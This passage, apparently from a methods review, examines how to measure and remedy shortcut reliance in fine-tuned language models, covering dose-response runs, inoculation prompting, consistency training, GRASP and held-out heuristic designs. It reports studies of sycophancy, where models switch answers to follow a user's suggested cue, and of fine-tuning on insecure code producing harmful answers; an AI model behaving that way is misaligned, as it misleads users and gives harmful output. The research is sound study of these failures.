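If the gap rises with predictivity, the correlation probably causes it, since little else changes between the training sets. If the gap stays the same, the model either cannot detect the heuristic or finds the core feature easier to learn. Training the same model to predict overlap instead of entailment would show which explanation is right. A gap that is already large at 50% predictivity comes from pre-training or from the conflicting texts being harder.

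The gap may also appear only at 100% predictivity. The benchmark then cannot fairly test remedies that need exceptions, because the model doesn't use the shortcut at the lower predictivities, where exceptions exist. If the gap also appears below 100%, a reasonable choice for testing remedies is the lowest predictivity at which uptake is at least twice its margin of error, or about 12 points here.

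### A dose-response run on two small models

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, carried out runs of this kind on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which have about a billion parameters each. One task was SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and varied the share of the training set that received this treatment. The table gives accuracy on altered test sentences minus accuracy on unaltered ones:

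| Altered share of training data | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.4 points | 17.4 points |
| 95% | 17.8 points | 19.0 points |
| 99% | 51 points | 39 points |

As the alteration rate rose from 0% to 99%, accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma. Much of the drop came between 95% and 99%, so the cue's effect would have looked fairly mild in a study that stopped at 95%.

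Capitals always mean "negative" in the training data, whatever the altered share, but the share determines how strongly lower case predicts "positive". The usual copy of SST-2 is entirely in lower case, so the unaltered negative sentences look like positive ones. If the labels are balanced, a lower-case sentence is positive with a probability of 91%, 95% and 99% at the three strengths. A model that followed case alone would call every unaltered test sentence positive and score about 50%, so Llama's 49.0% is consistent with complete reliance on the cue.

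Singh's second cue was a prefix, "Speaker 1:" for positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" for negative ones. Gemma still scored 84.2% on unaltered sentences at the 99% level, which made this cue seem weaker, but those sentences have no prefix, so the model can fall back on sentiment. Swapping the prefixes would be a better check of uptake because it would show what Gemma does with the wrong prefix, and it might reveal much more reliance on the cue.

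For the third cue, word overlap in MNLI, Singh selected examples instead of altering them. Overlap counted as high if it was above the training data's median. At 99%, Llama scored 95.8% on aligned pairs and 81.1% on a balanced test, and Gemma scored 93.7% and 82.3%. Singh reports the difference between these scores, 14.7 points for Llama. If half of the balanced test is aligned, its score is the average of the aligned and conflicting scores, so Llama must have scored about 66% on conflicting pairs. That makes its shortcut gap about 29 points, twice the reported figure, and Gemma's about 23.

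The overlap run also shows why the control should have 50% aligned pairs. With 0% aligned pairs in training, Llama scored 17.1 points lower on aligned pairs than on the balanced test. Singh attributes this to the aligned test being harder, but Llama may instead have learned the reversed rule, because a training set without aligned pairs has a perfect correlation in the opposite direction.

### What accuracy alone can hide

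*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training a model on written responses. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also use bad responses. The researchers built nine training tasks in mathematics, answering questions about documents, and following instructions with constraints. In some tasks, the good responses contained an irrelevant feature, such as a date or the word "the". In others, the good responses came from an unusually narrow range, such as sums whose answers all lay between 1 and 5. Either 10% or 90% of the data was affected. The researchers used three sizes of Llama, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and trained 162 models in total.

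Accuracy often, but not always, fell when 90% of the data was affected. In mathematics, DPO and KTO did better than SFT, and accuracy mostly stayed level or rose slightly as the affected share increased. SFT did better on most of the document tasks, often scoring about 40–48% compared with 30–34% for DPO and KTO. One of the large drops was on a document task in which every good response in the affected data was "no answer", and a model that learns to give that reply will get most questions wrong.

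Stable accuracy does not show that a model ignored the cue. It could learn to put "the" in every solution and still get the sums right. Counting how often the responses contain the cue, before and after training, would measure uptake more directly. The 10% condition is not a control, because it still contains the cue. The three methods also learn from different correlations. SFT does not train on the bad responses, so it can teach a model to produce dates but not that dates distinguish good answers from bad ones. The researcher should therefore check uptake separately for each method.

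A strong shortcut can also make training methods look equally good. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend. A typical question is where one character thinks another will look for an object. The researchers had a language model propose simple rules for answering the questions in eight benchmarks. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured links between the answers and surface features such as length. Four benchmarks failed this audit. In one of them, Hi-ToM, a rule based on where the object was when a certain character left the scene was right 95% of the time.

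They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and with two forms of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The model wrote out its reasoning in only one of these. The accuracies are averages over three runs:

| Training method | ExploreToM (failed the audit) | OpenToM (passed) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 95.8% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no written reasoning | 96.1% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, written reasoning | 94.3% | 89.1% |

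Written reasoning came last on ExploreToM and first on OpenToM. Only 1.8 points separate the methods on ExploreToM, so the safer conclusion is that the shortcut hid their differences. It also hid the benefit of a larger model. After SFT, a 3-billion-parameter version scored 96.4% on ExploreToM, slightly more than the larger model, but was nearly six points behind it on OpenToM.

Training on ExploreToM lowered the 7B model's accuracy on Hi-ToM from 43.6% to between 34.0% and 35.3%, depending on the method. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that shortcuts harm generalisation. But Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own, so the drop may partly reflect a conflict between the two shortcuts. ExploreToM and OpenToM also differ in their stories and questions. Subsampling a single benchmark into sets with and without the shortcut would separate its effect from these other differences.

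### Remedies that know the shortcut

After confirming that the model has learned the shortcut, the researcher can test each remedy against a shortcut it was designed for. The result is a practical upper limit for later tests, because a remedy is unlikely to do better against a shortcut it was designed without information about.

Singh tested a remedy that acts on the model's internal representations. During training, it fits two linear classifiers to them, one predicting the label and the other the cue. If their weight vectors are w₁ and w₂, the entanglement of label and cue is |cos(w₁, w₂)|, which is 0 when the vectors are perpendicular and 1 when they point along the same line. The remedy adds a penalty for this alignment to the training loss. The classifiers learn from a separate pool of examples balanced for the cue, so the researcher has to know what the cue is. Singh compared the penalty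 with Just Train Twice at the 99% level, on unaltered sentences or balanced pairs:

| Cue and model | No remedy | Penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitals, Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker prefix, Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker prefix, Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Word overlap, Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap, Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

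The penalty appears to work well for capitals and overlap. However, all four gains are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2, which would be very unlikely in separate training runs. Somebody should replicate the result before using it as a ceiling. The experiment also has no control arm, so we can't tell how much accuracy was left to recover.

Just Train Twice, which trains a second time with extra weight on the examples misclassified in the first round, helped only slightly. On the capitals task, Llama got 7 of 10,000 examples wrong in the first round, although about 100 of the sentences were unaltered. The model had fitted nearly all of these exceptions to the shortcut, so there was very little to reweight in the second round.

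Without a remedy, Llama scored 69.6% in the remedy experiment but 49.0% in the dose-response run, at the same nominal shortcut strength. One likely reason is that the remedy experiment used 10,000 training examples and the dose-response run apparently used 2,000, so the model saw about 100 unaltered sentences instead of 20. But Gemma's score hardly changed, so the number of unaltered sentences cannot be the whole explanation. In any case, the uptake check should use the same training set as the test of the remedy.

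The check is still necessary when entanglement is low. Entanglement for the speaker prefix was only 0.007 in Llama, yet the model did 14 points worse without the prefix than with it.

### Restaurant reviews and inoculation prompting

CEBaB is a set of restaurant reviews labelled for overall sentiment and for topics such as food, service and ambiance. *Inoculation Prompting* used it to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate each review from 0 to 4. The training data included reviews that mentioned ambiance only if they were rated 3 or 4, and other reviews only if they were rated 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the review's topics, which made the correlation easier to learn. The correlation was reversed in the test data.

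The shortcut only narrows the rating to one half of the scale, so the model still has to tell a 3 from a 4. If the test completely reverses the shortcut, a model that always follows it will choose from the wrong half and score 0%.

In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. One version was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The researchers removed the instruction for the test. The method is meant to teach the model to favour ambiance when told to, rather than by default.

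They tried six such instructions and averaged the results over at least ten training runs. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, measured against a model trained on reviews without it. Even the worst did much better than ordinary training followed by a test prompt saying that any review could receive any rating. Training instructions that made the same claim about food or shoe size helped much less, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

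Before training, the researchers measured how strongly each instruction made the model use the shortcut. They subtracted the model's accuracy on reversed data from its accuracy on aligned data to get its shortcut gap under that instruction. The correlation between this gap and accuracy after training was 0.90, so a researcher can screen instructions without training a model for each one.

A simple model in the paper explains why. Let T₀ be the initial model's reliance on the shortcut under a neutral prompt, Tₛ its reliance under the instruction, and T* the reliance that the training data reward. Training with the instruction only has to make up the difference between Tₛ and T*. If a fraction k of that change carries over to the neutral prompt, then

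final reliance = T₀ + k(T* − Tₛ)

Suppose T₀ is 10, T* is 100 and k is 1. Training with a neutral prompt raises reliance to 100. If the instruction already produces a reliance of 70, training adds only 30, so reliance under the neutral prompt rises from 10 to 40. In a separate experiment on writing style, k was usually close to 1.

The method also worked when food was the shortcut and the prompts did not list the topics. But when the researchers instructed the models in the test prompt to favour ambiance, the inoculated model was less accurate than one trained without inoculation, so it could still use the shortcut on request. The method is also limited against unknown shortcuts, because the developer must know the shortcut to write the training instruction.

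### Consistency training on similar reviews

Consistency training encourages a model to give similar answers across different prompts or samples, usually without new human labels. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* applied seven such methods to models first trained on 2,019 filtered CEBaB reviews to teach them the ambiance shortcut. The researchers compared the rate of shortcut answers before and after each method. As a form of uptake check, they excluded runs in which the first stage of training had not produced the unwanted behaviour.

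Among the remaining runs, an average of 40.3% of answers on the conflicting test reviews followed the shortcut before consistency training. This figure includes ordinary errors as well as uptake of the shortcut, because a model trained without the correlation would also misjudge some reviews. A control arm of models trained that way would show how many.

Consistency training had no systematic effect on the shortcut rate, which fell in 86 of 173 runs. For the five methods that train a model on its own answers, the average change was between −3.9 and +2.5 points. Matching the model's internal activations on paired prompts raised the rate by 9.5 points on average, while bias-augmented consistency training, which matches the model's outputs, lowered it by 13.2 points. Neither method's effect was consistent enough in direction across runs to rule out chance.

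This is to be expected if the model applies the shortcut consistently, since agreement between its answers doesn't show whether ambiance should matter. The reviews used in the second stage probably came from the other half of the filtered set. If so, the shortcut would have predicted the correct half of the scale there too, and the model's own answers would not have pushed it away from the shortcut.

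The results were better for models with 70 billion parameters, where the shortcut rate fell in nine of ten runs, by an average of 25.5 points across all ten. But there was only one run for each combination of model and method, so this needs repeating. The entrenchment in the paper's title refers mainly to sycophancy, which decreased in only 43 of 174 runs.

### Averaging over edited inputs

Counterfactual test-time augmentation is the remedy from Matton and colleagues that averages predictions over edited versions of each test input. If M(x_s) is the trained model's prediction for input x with the shortcut feature set to s, the final prediction is

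f(x) = Σ wₛ M(x_s), where the weights wₛ sum to 1

In the earlier example, the job description favours "paralegal" by 4 to 1, which alone supports a probability of 80%. A model that has learned the 95% correlation gives "paralegal" 17% if the person is a man and 99% if the person is a woman. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 58%, whichever gender appeared in the original text. That is too low, but Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights preserve the ranking of examples, provided the model has learned the training distribution correctly and the editor changes only the shortcut.

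Weighting each prediction by the chance of that gender given the job description also gets the probability right. For this description, the chance of a woman is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77%, and weighting the two predictions by 77% and 23% gives exactly 80%. The researchers estimate these weights from the probability that the model assigns to each edited text. They use the estimates only if three label-free checks suggest that the weights are reliable and worth having. Otherwise they use equal weights.

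One of those checks measures uptake as the average change in the model's log-odds when the editor changes the shortcut value. For gender and the 95% correlation, an ideal predictor's log-odds would shift by 2 ln 19, or about 5.9. Under this method, an average shift below 0.5 is too weak to justify estimating the weights.

The researchers fine-tuned six models in two ways, on the whole text or only on the answer, and tested them with the correlation reversed. These are the average ranking scores, where 0.5 is chance:

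| Task and training | No remedy | Averaged predictions | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, whole text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, answer only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Mathematics, whole text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Mathematics, answer only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |

For occupation, the method recovers nearly all the performance lost to the correlation. In mathematics, it beats balanced training by 0.037 in one setting, but this may not be a real improvement because each model had only one training run per setting. In the other setting, it falls well short of balanced training, recovering 84% of the loss. Averaging cancels the influence of the inserted opinion, but it cannot make up for anything the model failed to learn about judging solutions while the opinion predicted the labels so well.

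## Holding heuristics out of training

To test whether a remedy works on shortcuts its designers did not anticipate, researchers withhold some heuristics when applying it, then measure how much the model relies on them. The result depends on whether the model would have used the held-out heuristics without the remedy, and on how much they differ from the seen ones.

### Degrees of novelty

Suppose a researcher develops a remedy using word overlap in inference pairs. A later test could be new in any of these ways:

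| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Examples of a seen heuristic | Unseen pairs, with the same overlap rule |
| Values of the same feature | Pairs with 60% overlap, when training used only pairs above 80% or below 20% |
| A feature of the same family | Whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise |
| The kind of heuristic | The genre of the premise |
| The heuristic and the task | The word "book" in product reviews |

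A paper could describe success on any of these as "generalising to held-out shortcuts", so it needs to specify which degree it tested. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ask authors to state whether "held-out" means new questions or new types of cue. They used four kinds of consistency training to make two chat models ignore a user's suggestion, such as "I believe the answer is B". They tested the models on new questions, new wordings of the suggestion, new positions in the prompt, and five other types of cue. The other types included a false earlier answer attributed to the model, and a black square that marked the right answer in each worked example but a wrong one in the test question.

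The degrees are not a strict scale of difficulty. New wordings made little difference as long as the suggestion came before the answer options, as it did in training. But when the researchers moved the same suggestion to the end of the prompt, two of the four remedies removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow it. A new wording and a new position are both new values of the same feature, so even researchers who claim only that a remedy works on new values should state what they changed.

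When a test changes both the heuristic and the task, either change could cause a poor result. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) largely avoids this problem. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to resist suggested answers, then tested it on suggested answers and eight other biases, mostly using the same four new question sets. The change of questions therefore affected both the bias seen in training and most of the held-out ones.

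### The model needs a reason to follow the heuristic

Suppose the researcher trains a model with the remedy on the 4,800 pairs in which overlap predicts the label, then tests whether it relies on genre. If genre and label are independent in those pairs, a model trained without the remedy will probably not rely on genre either. Both models would have a genre gap near zero, and the remedy would seem to protect against a shortcut that was never in the training data.

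According to earlier work described in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), a feature's influence depends on how easily the model can extract it after pre-training and on the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data. Genre may be easy to extract, but in this example the fine-tuning data contain no evidence for it. The researcher can choose a heuristic that the model already follows, supply the evidence after the remedy, or supply it at the same time as the remedy. These three designs test different claims.

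### Using reliance from earlier training

The simplest design uses heuristics that the model already follows. Chua and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, whose answers shifted towards the biased option by 14 to 67 percentage points, depending on the held-out bias. They picked question sets on which the model was strongly biased, and separately reported a few biases that had no effect on it.

Fine-tuning with a remedy for shortcuts does not necessarily remove those a model has already learned. *LEVI* (2024) considers a pre-trained model that gives weight to a spurious feature which is always zero in the fine-tuning data. In a linear model, the gradient for a weight is proportional to its feature's value, so fine-tuning leaves that weight unchanged. If the fine-tuning data contains another spurious feature, the final model relies on both.

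If the remedy reduces such a habit without training on it, it can remove existing reliance on an unseen heuristic, but this does not show that it would stop the model from learning a new shortcut. The researcher also cannot choose how strong the original correlation was, and usually does not know where it came from.

This design needs a control for the extra training. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of GPT-3.5 on its own answers to ordinary prompts. Its average held-out bias fell from 43 to 38 points, while the remedy lowered it to 27, so about a third of the apparent improvement came without any training against bias. Such a control also guards against regression to the mean. If researchers choose the tests on which a model happened to look most biased, its score may improve on a second measurement even if its bias hasn't changed.

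The starting gap can depend heavily on the model and the prompt. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted how often a cue made a model switch from a correct answer to the one the cue suggested. This happened about 5,950 times with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and 11 times with the base version. In four of the five model families, the base version switched less than 4% as often as the chat version. A test on those base models would have almost no gap to remove.

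But base models may not be as resistant as these counts suggest. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that four of six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format even without a cue, which left few correct answers for a cue to change. In plain text, the base models often followed cues. Researchers should therefore measure the starting gap with the same model and prompt format as the final test, and report how many questions the model answered correctly without the cue.

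### Training on a new shortcut after the remedy

To test whether a remedy gives lasting protection, the researcher can apply it first and then try to teach the model a new shortcut:

1. Train one model with the remedy and one without it on data in which overlap predicts the label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of each in the ordinary way on new pairs in which genre predicts the label 90% of the time.
3. Fine-tune another copy of each on the same number of new pairs, with genre and label independent.
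4. Measure the genre gap of all four models.

For each starting model, the uptake of the new shortcut is the model's gap after step 2 minus its gap after step 3. If uptake is 30 points without the remedy and 12 with it, the remedy made the model less likely to learn the genre shortcut. The researcher should also check that the model with the remedy learned the task equally well in step 3, because a model that learns everything more slowly would also learn less of the shortcut.

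This design suits only remedies that change the model permanently. Averaging predictions over edited inputs doesn't change the model's weights, so it cannot affect later training. Reweighting the training examples works only while the researcher applies it. Either method could prevent every shortcut it is used on and still have no effect in this design.

The design also needs more data because the two stages should use different pairs. Dividing the 8,000 training pairs equally between them would cut the largest control arm for overlap from 4,800 pairs to 2,400. The researcher could use another benchmark for the second stage, but then the task would be new as well.

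If the protected model learns the genre shortcut, the remedy may never have covered genre, or the second round of training may have undone it. Measuring the overlap gap again after step 3 helps to tell these apart. If that gap has also returned, the second round probably undid the remedy.

Gupta and colleagues tested part of this design. After applying their four remedies, they fine-tuned the models for 125 steps on ordinary instruction data, in which no held-out cue predicted the answer. The models then followed the original cue more often, and the Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the same fine-tuning also made the original, unprotected model follow cues more, so the remedies were not solely responsible for the losses. After subtracting that increase, the researchers could not distinguish the Gemma models' losses from variation between runs.

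### Correlating two heuristics and naming one

In the remaining design, both heuristics predict the label in the training data, but the researcher supplies the remedy with information about only one. This is closest to the usual situation of developers, who know about some of the correlations in their data and not others. A paper using this design should make clear that the other heuristic is still present in the training data. The design suits remedies that take instructions in words, like that of Lamb and colleagues, because the researcher can name overlap and leave out genre.

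The two heuristics should be independent of each other within each label. Otherwise, a remedy that suppresses the overlap heuristic will also partly suppress the genre heuristic. If the two are independent and each is right 90% of the time, both are right on 81% of examples, only one is right on 18%, and both are wrong on 1%, which is 48 pairs in a set of 4,800. The test set needs many more pairs on which both are wrong, so the researcher should balance it over all eight combinations of label, overlap and genre.

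Image classifiers show why the test needs all these combinations. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, introduces UrbanCars, a set of pictures for testing whether models can tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background and an object beside the car each matched the type of car 95% of the time. When a remedy used labels for only one of these cues, the model often did worse on the other. One remedy, SUBG, resamples the training data using the labels it is given. With background labels alone, the drop in accuracy when only the object was misleading grew from 11.3 to 36.4 points. With object labels alone, the drop when only the background was misleading grew from 15.4 to 60.2 points. With both sets of labels, both drops were below 5 points, but accuracy on data like the training set fell to 71.1%, from 97.6% under ordinary training.

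Part of the trade-off comes from how Li and colleagues measured it. Their results imply these accuracies for the four combinations of cues:

| Cues in the test image | Ordinary training | SUBG with background labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both point to the right answer | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| Only the object misleads | 86.5% | 56.2% |
| Only the background misleads | 83.2% | 93.9% |
| Both mislead | 29.3% | 56.8% |

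By Bayes' rule, each cue should multiply the odds of an answer by 19 or by 1/19. When only the object misleads, the two factors cancel out, and the model can answer from the car itself. When both cues mislead, the odds of the right answer fall by a factor of 361. SUBG removes the background's influence, including its help when only the object misleads. Accuracy on those images can therefore drop further even if the model relies on the object no more than before.

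It is fairer to average the object's shortcut gap over helpful and misleading backgrounds, and that average rose only from about 33 to 38 points. With object labels alone, however, the background's gap, averaged the same way, rose from about 37 to 64 points, so suppressing one shortcut did increase the model's use of the other. A test of this design should average the held-out gap over both values of the seen heuristic and score the seen heuristic as well.

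### GRASP, a remedy without labels

GRASP goes further than this design because it receives no label for any unwanted factor. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* describes the method in three steps. The researcher first fine-tunes the model normally, using small matrices of weight changes in each layer. The strongest component of each matrix, found by singular value decomposition, is taken to be the unwanted factor. The researcher then discards these weight changes and trains again from the original model, subtracting from each gradient the part that lies along that component. If u and v are the component's output and input directions, the new gradient is

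g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The model keeps whatever it already knew about the factor, but fine-tuning cannot strengthen its influence in that direction.

This works only if the strongest component really is the unwanted factor. The paper proves a bound under the assumptions that the factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, that the task spreads its influence over many directions, and that the factor produces a much larger learning signal than the task. For a large dataset, the match between the component and the factor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least about

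1 − 2m / (a√r)

where a is the strength of the factor's average signal, m is that of the task, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the factor's signal is five times as strong and the task has 25 directions, the match is at least 0.92. If the factor is not especially surprising to the pre-trained model, the bound guarantees nothing.

The researchers tested GRASP on three kinds of fine-tuning data. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Among coherent answers, 4.0% were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning and none were after GRASP. Performance on the coding task fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. A version that used labelled answers to find the unwanted direction reduced the harmful rate to 0.6% after one pass through the data, but the rate rose to 3.3% after two. In a smaller model trained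 on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced harmful answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%.

The third dataset consisted of financial advice from Reddit. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%. GRASP limited the rise to 39.7%, which removed 55% of the drift. The financial content of the answers scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 without it, but the original model scored 1.69, so fine-tuning made the financial content worse in both cases.

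None of these datasets was subsampled in the sense used here. A language model wrote the first two. The researchers selected the Reddit posts by political lean, taking 2,385 right-leaning and 1,022 neutral ones, but the posts had no task labels that lean could predict, and there were no left-leaning posts to act as conflicting examples. The researchers compared GRASP with the original model, not with one trained on politically balanced posts. The experiments show that a remedy can weaken an unwanted factor that nobody labelled, but they do not give a transfer score because there was no second, labelled heuristic for comparison.

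GRASP may be harder to apply to the 4,800 inference pairs. Because each pair has only two possible answers, the task itself could produce the strongest component, and removing it would damage the model. If overlap and genre both predicted the label, the strongest component might contain one of them or a mixture of both. The paper extends the theory to several components, but someone would still have to check what each represents.

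*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents another method that needs no shortcut labels. The method, ACE, is for training data in which two rules fit every label. It trains several classifiers to agree on the training data and to disagree more on the unlabelled test inputs where they already disagree most. A person can then use a few labelled test examples to choose the classifier that follows the intended rule. This is a different kind of held-out test, because ACE trains on inputs where the shortcut fails, although without their labels. ACE also needs an estimate of the minimum rate at which the rules disagree in the new data, and it did poorly when that estimate was too high.

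### The share removed and the transfer score

Whichever design the researcher uses, the simplest measure of success is the share of the shortcut gap that the remedy removes:

share removed = (gap without remedy − gap with remedy) / gap without remedy

Transfer compares the shares for unseen and seen heuristics:

transfer = share removed for unseen heuristic / share removed for seen heuristic

Suppose both gaps are 40 points without the remedy. With it, the gap for the seen heuristic falls to 8 points and the gap for the unseen one to 30. The remedy has removed 80% of the first gap and 25% of the second, so transfer is 25/80, or 0.31. A score of 1 would mean that the remedy worked equally well on both. A negative score would mean that it increased reliance on the unseen heuristic while reducing reliance on the seen one.

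This example assumes that the control models have no gap. If they have gaps, the researcher should subtract them first. With a control gap of 6 points for each heuristic, the shares become 94% and 29%, but transfer is still 0.31. With control gaps of 6 points for the seen heuristic and 15 for the unseen one, transfer becomes 0.43.

The transfer ratio can be high even when the remedy is bad. A remedy that does almost nothing, removing 5% of the seen gap and 4% of the unseen gap, scores 0.8. One that reduced the model to guessing would remove both gaps and score a perfect 1. Papers should therefore report the ratio together with the share of each gap removed and the accuracies used to calculate those shares.

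### The sample size is the number of heuristics

With 300 test pairs in each cell, the 25% in this example has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. More pairs would reduce that margin, but the estimate would still cover only this one heuristic, and a claim about unseen heuristics in general needs a sample of heuristics.

Suppose the researcher has six heuristics and develops the remedy six times, leaving out a different one each time. The remedy removes 25%, 60%, 5%, −10%, 45% and 25% of the gap for the omitted heuristics. The mean is 25% and the standard deviation is 25.5 points, so the standard error is 25.5/√6 = 10.4 points. With six results, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either way, from −2% to 52%. The remedy might therefore remove anywhere from none to about half of the gap for a typical unseen heuristic.

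Testing on more pairs would hardly help. If each result has a margin of 14 points, measurement error accounts for only about 8% of the variance among the six results. Eliminating it would narrow the interval by about one point on each side. The researcher would need about 28 heuristics to get a margin of 10 points with the same spread.

Even the interval from −2% to 52% is too narrow, because it treats the six results as independent. Any two versions of the remedy share four of their five training heuristics, so a peculiarity of one heuristic can affect most of the results. The same problem occurs in cross-validation, where researchers divide a dataset into parts and test on each part in turn. *Cross-validation* (2021) explains that the usual intervals are too narrow because every data point is used for both training and testing, and that in difficult cases they miss the true value two to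 three times as often as they should. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that across 2,047 tabular datasets the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time.

If c is the correlation between any two of n results, the correct standard error is larger than the simple one by a factor of

√[(1 + (n − 1)c) / (1 − c)]

With six results and a correlation of only 0.2, the factor is 1.58, and the interval widens to between −17% and 67%. The researcher can't estimate c from a single set of six results. Roth cites a related proof that no estimate of the variance in cross-validation is unbiased for every kind of data.

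The calculation also treats the six heuristics as a random sample, but they are usually the ones that were easiest to define. At best, the interval applies to other heuristics that are easy to define.

### Leave-one-out, fixed splits and whole families

Leaving out one heuristic at a time makes full use of a small collection, because each heuristic serves as a test for a version of the remedy trained on all the others. With one more version trained on all six, the researcher can compare the share removed for each heuristic when the remedy has and has not seen it. Some heuristics are easier to remove than others, so if the seen and unseen heuristics are different, a low transfer score may only mean that the unseen ones were harder. The main drawback is the amount of training, since seven versions with three random seeds each require 21 runs.

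A fixed split needs fewer training runs than leave-one-out. A researcher might train the remedy on four heuristics and test it on the other two, much as Lamb and colleagues trained on six kinds of social bias and tested on three others. A fixed split also makes it easier to keep the test heuristics unseen, because the people who design the remedy need not know which heuristics will be tested. In leave-one-out, the designers have usually seen all the heuristics, and each adjustment they make after seeing the results weakens the claim that any heuristic was unseen.

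But two heuristics are a very small sample. If the six shares stayed the same, the average for a test pair could range from −2.5% to 52.5%, depending on which two the researcher chose. Even the fairly similar results of 45% and 25% would have a 95% margin of error of 127 points around their mean, making that mean useless as an estimate for heuristics in general. A fixed split can still show which of two remedies does better on its two test heuristics.

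Both methods can leave a heuristic in training that closely resembles the test heuristic. For example, training a remedy on word overlap also trains it indirectly on hypotheses copied from the premise. Holding out one whole family of heuristics at a time, such as all those based on overlap or all those based on negation, avoids this. It is the best test of whether a remedy works on a different kind of heuristic from those in training.

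Appearance does not always show which heuristics belong to the same family. Gupta and colleagues found that models process suggested answers, false earlier answers, irrelevant facts and wrongly labelled examples largely through the same few attention heads, although these cues look different. In two models, they chose heads without using one type of cue, then tested them on that cue. Resetting the heads to their state when the cue was absent still reversed 60% to 98% of the errors it had caused. A remedy that acted on those heads could therefore do well in a leave-one-out test without covering any other mechanism. They also found that suggested answers and false earlier answers, which look closely related, correspond to different directions in a model's internal representations, and in Llama to roughly opposite ones. Sorting heuristics by appearance is a reasonable start, but the right families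 may differ between models.

Holding out whole families leaves a smaller sample. Suppose the six heuristics form three families of two, in the order listed, and the shares removed do not change. The family averages are 42.5%, −2.5% and 35%. Their mean is still 25%, but the 95% interval now runs from about −35% to 85%. In practice the shares would probably fall too, because the remedy could no longer learn from another heuristic in the same family. A researcher with only a few families should report each one separately rather than rely on the average.

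## What held-out tests have found

In published tests on unseen heuristics, some remedies did not reduce the model's reliance on them, while others reduced it at least as much as for the seen heuristics. The results differ partly because the remedies differ, but much of the variation comes from what the researchers withheld and what they compared the result with. Most of the tests use habits the model learned in earlier training, and few use a subsampled benchmark.

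### Focus instruction tuning on MNLI and BBQ

The study closest to the subsampling method is by Lamb and colleagues, who presented focus instruction tuning at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. Focus instruction tuning adds an instruction to each training example, such as to ignore the genre of the text, and the target answer depends on that instruction. For example, if the researchers link government texts to "entailment", the target for a contradictory pair from a government report is "contradiction" when the instruction is to ignore genre, but "entailment" when it is to focus on genre.

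Researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on SMNLI, their subsampled version of MNLI. In the training split, each genre has a predictivity of 1/3, which is chance level for three labels. Three test splits have predictivities of 1/3, 0.9 and 0.1, and a fourth links each genre to a different label 90% of the time. The researchers also built a similar range of test splits from three genres kept out of training.

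The SMNLI training data resembles the control arm of the running example, because genre would not help a model trained on the true labels. Only the instruction to focus on genre links genre to the label. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can switch a rule on and off when asked, whereas training on a correlated split tests whether it avoids relying on a rule that helps predict the training labels.

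The models stayed above 80% accuracy on the held-out genres, but this test is easy. They had never learned to associate those genres with any label, so the instruction had no shortcut to suppress.

When instructed to focus on genre, the models scored poorly on the new genres because they could not know which label the researchers had assigned to each. The scores still show that the instruction had an effect, since the focus-tuned models' scores stayed about the same as predictivity fell, while the comparison models' scores dropped. Under this instruction, a model that always gave the true label would score 90% at a predictivity of 0.9 and 10% at a predictivity of 0.1.

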